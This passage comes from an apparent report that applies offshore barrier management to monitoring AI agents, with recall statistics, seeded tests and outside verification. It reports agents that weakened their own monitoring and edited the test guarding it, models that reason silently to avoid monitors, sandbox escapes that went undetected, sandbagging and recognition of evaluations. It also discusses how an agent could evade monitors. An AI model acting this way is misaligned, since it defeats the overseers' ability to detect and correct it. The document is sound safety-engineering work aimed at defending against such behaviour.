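In the earlier example, the monitor misses 1% of easy sessions and 41% of hard ones, or 5% overall. If an agent's choices made half of its serious sessions hard, the monitor would miss 21% of them, and if all of them were hard, it would miss 41%. The company's test would still show a 5% miss rate. Adding a second monitor of the same kind would reduce the 41% only to about 17%, which is ten times the joint miss rate calculated earlier.

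The second premise slightly understates the threat from fires. Shirvill found that weaknesses were always at places such as joints and fixings, and that a high-velocity jet would penetrate any gap, so a jet fire can reach the weakest point without intent. But the fire in the next test did not change because the manufacturer had strengthened its jacket, whereas a model could change its behaviour in response to a stronger control.

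The third premise holds for only some serious sessions. Most of the misbehaviour OpenAI saw came from overeager agents, which may not take the monitor into account, and failure rates from realistic tests remain meaningful for such cases. It is uncertain how long these cases will remain the majority, and AISI reports that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

The argument is sound for the cases it covers, but it is only an argument against failure rates, and much of a performance standard is about other things.

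### Barriers against intruders

PSA already applies its barrier scheme to people who may study the barriers. The memorandum's appendix lists security functions that include detecting an attack, delaying the attackers, denying them access, verifying the alarm, responding and restoring operations. In one example, three people with limited knowledge but high motivation try to break into a supply base and put explosives in a basket bound for an offshore facility. The example describes the attackers but doesn't estimate how often such attacks will happen. The camera requirement covers people who creep or jump as well as those who walk.

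Instead of a failure rate, the appendix uses a principle called balanced security, which requires the total delay from the security measures to be longer than the response time. In the running example, the 27-minute response is fast enough if a password thief needs 30 minutes, as the company assumed. But the 30-minute figure is a guess about the attacker's skill, and a more capable agent might need only five minutes.

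The company can replace the guess with delays it controls. It could keep deleted customer data recoverable for 24 hours and limit how many records any account can copy out in an hour. The response would then be fast enough even against a very fast agent, provided the agent can't remove the delays.

This reply is incomplete, because a delay helps only if someone detects the attack before the delay ends. If the monitor misses the session, the 24 hours may pass without any response. PSA's appendix partly addresses this with security in depth, which means having several opportunities for detection during an attack. For instance, the company could send the owners of the customer data a daily list of deletions, which would give the company another chance to notice an unwanted deletion before it becomes permanent.

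Balanced security means that doors, walls and windows should resist intruders equally well, since strengthening a door does little if an intruder can get in through a weak window. For a monitor, the lowest recall for any kind of event therefore matters more than the average. Raising recall for password theft from 95% to 99% achieves little if recall for unauthorised deletions is 80% and the agent can do either.

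Nuclear security deals with the lack of attack frequencies in a similar way. Operators design against a design-basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant must withstand, including their number, knowledge, equipment and any help from insiders. Bloomfield and Rushby present this as the security version of a design-basis event. The EU chapter's group of ten professionals with up to €1 million serves much the same purpose.

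In the running example, the company could use its most capable agent as the threat, give it a full description of the monitor, and instruct it to reach customer data on a copy of the live systems. The company might require that none of 1,000 attempts causes lasting damage. A pass would support the claim that the barriers withstood this attacker, but it would not show what share of attacks by other models they would stop.

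Using this approach for AI is difficult for two reasons. The company would have to update the threat it designs against for each new model, and a model that hides its capabilities would make the barriers look stronger than they are. Some attacks will also exceed whatever threat the company chose. Bloomfield and Rushby regard resilience as much harder to achieve beyond the design basis than within it, and they emphasise planning for recovery. For the AI company, this means keeping backups that no agent can reach.

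### Requirements that still hold against an adversary

The security approach answers the objection by relying less on failure rates, but it does not make those rates meaningful again. An agent that deliberately avoids the monitor affects the requirements for the running example in different ways.

| Requirement | Against an agent that avoids the monitor |
|---|---|
| 95% recall and at most 5.2% failure on demand | They no longer predict performance, but remain useful as minimum standards |
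| At most 4 joint misses in 300 cases, and 90% for the whole chain | They no longer predict performance |
| At most 0.1% false alarms | Still meaningful, because harmless sessions do not try to avoid the monitor |
| 99.9% coverage | Too weak as an average; the requirement to cover every session that can reach a live system or the internet still holds |
| 99.9% uptime | Still adequate if the safe state works, because an outage then gives the agent no extra access |
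| Time limits for staff | Still meaningful once there is an alarm, because they measure the company's own response |
| Separate records, separate credentials and a manual stop | Still hold, because testers can check them directly |
| Permission rule | Still holds if the rule has no flaw |

The recall requirement is still worth keeping because a monitor that misses many ordinary cases is unlikely to do better against an agent that is trying to evade it. But the company can't multiply 95% by the number of attacks it expects and treat the result as a forecast of how many the monitor will catch.

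The permission rule remains useful against an adversary because a flawless rule blocks the connections it covers, whatever the agent tries. To allow for an adversary in Littlewood and Rushby's formula, the company can assume that the monitor misses everything. If the rule has a 1% chance of containing a flaw, the bound for the events it covers then rises from 0.05% to 1%, plus any allowance for causes of failure common to both barriers.

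But an agent that wanted to avoid the rule could cause a kind of harm the rule doesn't cover, where the company has only the monitor and its own ability to undo the damage. This is another reason to close more of the live systems to agents, and the company could verify that change without predicting what an agent will try.

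## Tracking degradation and verifying performance

A permission rule that blocks every agent from customer systems in January may have a dozen exceptions by June, each added for a sensible reason. A test shows a barrier's condition only on the day of the test. PSA expects companies to keep monitoring barriers for as long as a plant runs, because staff, equipment and operating conditions change after the design is finished. If an assumption behind a barrier stops being true, every later step that relied on that assumption is no longer justified.

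### How offshore companies follow their barriers

The main methods for equipment are function tests, inspection and maintenance. A function test makes a valve close or a detector respond, while an inspection looks for damage that has not yet caused a failure. Drills and table-top exercises check how people perform. PSA also wants companies to record real alarms and incidents, which can show whether a barrier met its requirements when it was needed.

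The Norwegian regulator publishes test results from across the industry in RNNP, its annual survey of risk levels. For each type of equipment, the survey compares the share of tests that failed with an industry benchmark. In reports from the 2010s, the benchmark was 1% for gas detectors and 0.5% for blowdown valves, which release pressure in an emergency.

RNNP calculates the share of failures in two ways, by pooling all the tests and by averaging the results of individual facilities. Suppose a large platform has 10 failures in 5,000 detector tests and a small one has 5 in 100. The pooled share is 0.3%, well within a 1% benchmark, but the average of the two facilities is 2.6%. The pooled figure almost completely hides the small platform's serious problem. An AI developer that pools its test results across all teams and kinds of event could hide a bad monitor in the same way.

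Between tests, companies keep a register of barriers that are out of order or bypassed, and compensate for them. PSA considers it crucial that a compensating measure reduces the risk for the same function and area. If some sessions in the running example bypass the monitor, the company can compensate by closing the live systems to the agents in those sessions. Adding a reviewer wouldn't compensate, because the reviewer never sees those sessions.

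PSA also says that companies should assess deviations together, because several small ones can be critical in combination. Suppose coverage and uptime have both slipped from 99.9% to 99.5%, recall has slipped from 95% to 93%, and reviewers now wrongly release 8% of real alarms instead of 5%. A manager could reasonably approve each deviation as minor. Together they reduce the share of serious sessions that the company stops from 90% to 85%, and raise the number that get through from 24 to 37 a year.

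Degradation may go unnoticed if a different team is responsible for each figure. In PSA's example, one discipline is responsible for a safety-critical valve, another for its instruments and a third for the pipeline. For an AI monitor, separate teams might write the prompt, run the logging service and schedule the reviewers.

### Indicators that only appear to show control

A company can collect all these numbers and still learn little. PSA warns that without committed management, barrier management soon turns into documentation of "how good we are" and a static display of indicators that only appear to show control.

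Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms a decision already made. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply the term to AI and argue that much of the work on AI safety cases concentrates on the decision to deploy a model, whereas in established industries the safety case begins with development and continues until the system is taken out of use. A recall figure has the same weakness if a company measures it before launch and then displays it for a year without measuring it again.

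A monitoring dashboard may stay green only because its tests are a year old, or because managers judge the team that writes the tests by the results. One defence is to record next to each indicator when it last led somebody to change something. An indicator that has never led to a change is measuring either something very stable or the wrong thing.

### Counting what a monitor does

Most of the offshore practices have a fairly direct counterpart.

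| Offshore practice | Counterpart for the monitor |
|---|---|
| Function test of a valve | Seeded test, in which a known bad case enters the monitor's input |
| Inspection | Comparison of the monitor's actual settings with the approved ones |
| Check that equipment is in service | Count of sessions that reached the monitor, against the records of the machines that ran them |
| Drill | Known bad cases in the reviewers' queue |
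| Register of bypassed barriers | List of exempt sessions, with an approver, an end date and a compensating measure |
| Control of modifications | New tests after a change to the monitor, the agents or their prompts |

Seeded tests need to go through the whole chain, including human review. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found a gap in what companies report. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag artificial attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard a flagged case. GovAI recommends reporting the share of activity that monitors cover in each type of deployment, the share of test attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. Reporting these figures separately helps a company find the weak step.

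The tests also add to the reviewers' work. If the company seeds 200 bad cases a week and the monitor flags 190, reviewing them all would take about 47 hours, nearly as long as reviewing the real alarms. The software could remove most of the seeded cases after the last automated check and let ten a week through to the reviewers. That gives 130 a quarter, of which reviewers would be expected to wrongly release six or seven. Ten alarms in an hour pause all agents, so the software also has to leave seeded cases out of that count.

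For the review backlog, there is a simple rule from queueing theory. In a queue that is neither growing nor shrinking,

average number of open alarms = alarms per hour × average hours that each stays open

With 1.4 alarms an hour, each open for an average of 15 minutes, about 0.35 alarms are open at any given time on average. If the review screen usually shows three, the average delay is more than two hours. The company should still track how many decisions miss the deadline, because a good average can include a few alarms that waited all night.

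The number of alarms is a useful indicator that takes no extra work to collect. The monitor raises about 235 a week. If alarms were independent, the weekly count would rarely fall below 190 or rise above 280. A drop to 150 would be a strong sign that something had changed, though the company couldn't tell from the count alone whether the agents had improved or the monitor had become less sensitive.

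### What 200 seeded tests a week can detect

Suppose each week's 200 seeded cases are new and the monitor misses 5% of such cases. The expected number of misses is 10, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1. The chance of 17 or more comes from adding up the binomial probabilities:

P(17 or more) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ for k from 17 to 200 = 2.4%

C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cases the monitor misses. A count of 17 misses is unusual in any one week, but an unchanged monitor would produce one about every ten months. Such a count is reason enough to investigate but not to stop all work.

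If the miss rate rose to 8%, the expected count would be 16, still below the limit, so the company would get a signal in only 43% of weeks. It would notice the rise after a little over two weeks on average, but about one time in ten it would take more than four.

The company can choose a different limit or combine several weeks.

| Signal | How often it occurs if the monitor still misses 5% | Chance per period if it misses 8% | Average wait at 8% |
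|---|---|---|---|
| 17 misses in a week | Every 10 months | 43% | 2.3 weeks |
| 20 misses in a week | Every 7 years | 18% | 5.6 weeks |
| 25 misses in a week | Practically never | 2% | About a year |
| 56 misses in four weeks | Every 9 years | 87% | 4.6 weeks |

The four-week total is clearly better than the weekly limit of 20 because it gives slightly fewer false signals and usually detects the rise sooner. A company could use it with the limit of 17, which is quicker but less reliable.

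A month's delay in detecting a rise this small is tolerable. With 240 serious sessions a year, an increase in the miss rate from 5% to 8% means about seven more misses a year, or 0.6 in a month. Larger failures show up faster. If a bad update made the monitor miss half of all cases, it would reach 25 misses after about 50 tests, in less than two days.

A decline that affects only one kind of event is harder to detect. Suppose the 200 cases are split equally among four kinds, and the miss rate for one kind jumps from 5% to 17% while the others stay at 5%. The overall rate is then 8%, which the company would detect as slowly as before. If it checks each group of 50 separately and investigates when the monitor misses seven or more, it has a 77% chance of noticing in the first week. But with four separate counts, an unchanged monitor would give a false signal in nearly 5% of weeks, so the first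 response should be small, such as running another 50 cases of that kind.

Writing 200 new cases a week, or over 10,000 a year, is a lot of work. Repeating old ones takes less, but an unchanged monitor misses mostly the same cases each time. A repeated set is therefore good for noticing that something has changed but provides hardly any new evidence about recall.

### Re-verification after a change

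PSA wants companies to assess how each modification affects the barriers, and it counts new staff, reorganisations and renegotiated contracts as modifications. AI developers modify their systems much more often than platform operators do. Some of their changes, such as a new sentence in the monitor's prompt, also look too small to matter.

| Change | What the company checks before relying on the monitor again |
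|---|---|
| The monitor's model or prompt | Old and new versions judge the same cases, then the new one takes the full recall test |
| The score at which the software acts | Recall and false alarms at the new score |
| The agents' model or prompt | The full recall test, with cases from the new agents |
| The agents' tools or permissions | The list of events, the coverage count and the most serious incident |
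| The logging service | A seeded case from each type of machine, followed from start to finish |
| Reviewers' shifts or contractor | Known bad cases in the queue and a timed drill |

Comparing the old and new monitors on the same cases is more sensitive than comparing two recall figures. Suppose the old version misses 8 of 300 cases and the new one misses 16. If they judged different cases, the gap could easily be chance. But if they judged the same 300 and disagreed on ten, with the new version wrong on nine, chance is a less likely explanation. If both were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and the new version would do at least this badly only about 1% of the time. The company should also read the nine cases, which may have something in common.

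Change control usually assumes that a person proposed the change. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened its monitoring during ordinary engineering work. In one case, the agent also altered the test meant to guarantee that monitoring. OpenAI did not rate either case at its highest severity, and neither run stopped automatically. The company has since told the model that reviews its agents' actions to block such changes. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload, and to end workloads that do not meet this requirement.

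The second measure would come close to a performance standard, depending on what the safety cases must contain. In the running example, the tests that guard the monitor should be kept where no agent account can edit them. A named person should also approve any change to the monitor or its settings, even if it is a small part of a much larger change.

### An unchanged monitor can get worse

An AI monitor can get worse while its own model, prompt and settings stay the same, because the company has given it a different model to watch. A gas detector that works as it did last year will still detect the same gas. The change of agent is therefore the most important row in the table above, and possibly the easiest to overlook, since the team that maintains the monitor has changed nothing.

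Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues forecast this problem in *Loss of Oversight*, which AISI published in May 2026. They used 25 expert interviews and a literature review to examine what overseers can learn from a model's behaviour, written reasoning, internal activity, memory and training for honesty. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. They recommended that developers track and report this erosion, design systems to stay easy to oversee, and invest in newer techniques as fallbacks.

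AISI then tracked several of these properties in its tests of new models. By December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. One measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to read. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without written reasoning that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

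Another measure is how well a model can leave something out of its written reasoning when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low scores for all 13 models tested, from 0.1% to 15.4%. AISI found that recent models do this better than earlier ones, though they still have trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often a model would leave things out unprompted.

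AISI also tested more directly whether models could escape undetected. In its weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

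Developers report the same trend. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. *astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's system card, according to which GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The post predicts that within a year, reading a model's reasoning will very probably no longer serve the purpose for which OpenAI now uses it. AISI is more cautious and still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

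OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, looks for the causes of the decline in monitorability. Models that predict text better before any further training can also do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can make a model better at controlling what it writes, as can training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. Still, better prediction is one of the main things developers want from a new model, so the decline looks more like a side effect of progress than an avoidable accident.

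Suppose the monitor in the running example catches 95% of serious sessions when the agent's reasoning reveals what it is doing, and 80% when the monitor has to rely on actions alone. The current agents' reasoning is revealing in every serious session. A new model arrives, and its reasoning is revealing in only 60% of them. Recall falls to

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89%

The monitor now misses 26 serious sessions a year instead of 12, although nobody has changed it. The weekly count of missed seeded cases stays at about 10 if those cases still come from the old agents. If they come from the new agents, it rises to about 22, and the company would probably notice in the first week.

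The seeded cases therefore have to come from the current agents, and the company should also run the monitor on some of them with the reasoning removed, to estimate how well it would do if readable reasoning disappeared. New models may well recognise a staged case. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when they are told about the monitor.

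Lost monitorability may be repairable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that substantially restored it in models whose earlier training had, for example, pushed their reasoning to be short or to satisfy a monitor. The method also made the behaviour of undamaged models easier to predict on three benchmarks. It would be the closest thing AI monitoring has to maintenance. But such training could also teach the agent to write reasoning that satisfies the monitor, which is one of the kinds of damage the method repaired. A company that uses the method has changed its agents, so it needs to repeat the recall test.

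### Who checks the results

The company that wants to keep its agents running could carry out all of these checks itself. British law requires offshore operators to have a verification scheme, under which an independent and competent person comments on the list of safety-critical elements, examines whether they are suitable and in good condition, and can record reservations. These verifiers may not check their own work, and they must be far enough removed from the responsible managers to stay objective, though the operator still chooses and pays them. After more than a decade of such schemes, HSE found that verification was not achieving what people expected, which suggests that making verification effective is harder than creating the role.

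AI developers have begun agreeing to let outsiders test their monitoring. In 2026, METR staff took part in three-week tests at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR (2026) reports that the first, in March, found several new weaknesses at Anthropic but none that severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. For the second, Rein and Kaufman had access to OpenAI's internal code and the monitors' prompts, interviewed about a dozen staff and wrote a 61-page internal report. The OpenAI test left out changes that were already under way, so parts of the public account may have been out of date when it appeared in October.

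METR's October 2026 review of a later Anthropic risk report shows why access to unpublished evidence matters. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, so that conclusion may not hold for the next model. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

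Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, wants to make such work more systematic. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside a developer and try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. In November, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) set out six such claims about monitoring. The first three are that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect a model running within the company but outside its control, and that the company can trust them.

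These claims match much of the template. The coverage claim is about integrity, the detection claim is about functionality, and trust overlaps with independence, though a trusted monitor can still share an agent's blind spots. The proposal deliberately leaves out sandboxes and blocking, so a developer could satisfy every claim and still be unable to stop a session in time. The claims also need numbers. "Monitors would detect it" can't be strictly true of a monitor that misses one case in 20, but an outsider can check whether a monitor misses at most 8 cases of 300. A performance standard would give Apollo's evaluators, who have no stake in the result, something exact to test.

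Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a trial, announced in November, in which a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. That right improves on arrangements in which the verifier's reservations mainly reach the operator, but four months is short compared with the life of a platform. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating problems.

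In the running example, the outside verifier would be most useful for writing tests. It could prepare 100 cases each quarter and keep them secret until the test. If the monitor misses 5% of the company's own cases but 15% of the verifier's, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the company's cases have become too easy or the verifier has thought of something the company overlooked.

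### Tracking lines for the running example

The company sets these limits before it needs them because, after a bad result, there will usually be a deadline and a plausible reason to continue.

| Tracking line | Expected | Investigate | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded tests, 200 a week from the current agents | About 10 misses | 17 misses in a week, 56 in four weeks, or 7 of 50 for one kind of event | 25 misses in a week |
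| Coverage, checked daily | At least 99.9%, and every session that can reach a live system or the internet | Below 99.9% | Any unmonitored session on a live system without an approved exemption |
| Exemptions, checked daily | Each has an approver, a compensating measure and an end within 24 hours | More than five open at once | An expired exemption is still in use |
| Alarms, counted weekly | About 235 | Below 190 or above 280 | – |
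| Review delay | Decision within 15 minutes | More than 5% of decisions late in a week | No reviewer or deputy available for 30 minutes |
| Known bad cases for reviewers, 130 a quarter | 6 or 7 wrongly released | 13 wrongly released | 20 wrongly released |
| Seeded tests without reasoning, 100 a month | About 20 misses | 30 misses | – |
| Changes | The required tests come first | A test is incomplete | A changed monitor or agent is in use after failing its test |
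| Whole chain, calculated weekly from the lines above | At least 90% of serious sessions stopped | Below 90% | Below 80% |

Stopping work means that the software pauses every session that can reach a live system or the internet. Agents confined to an isolated test copy may continue as long as the monitor is running. If the monitor's true miss rate is 5%, the limit of 25 will almost never stop work by chance. If the rate has risen to 8% and nobody has repaired the monitor, the limit will stop work about once a year.

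The manager responsible for the agents' output cannot lift the stop. Work resumes when the company has found the cause, the monitor has passed the full recall test again, and the outside verifier has seen the result.
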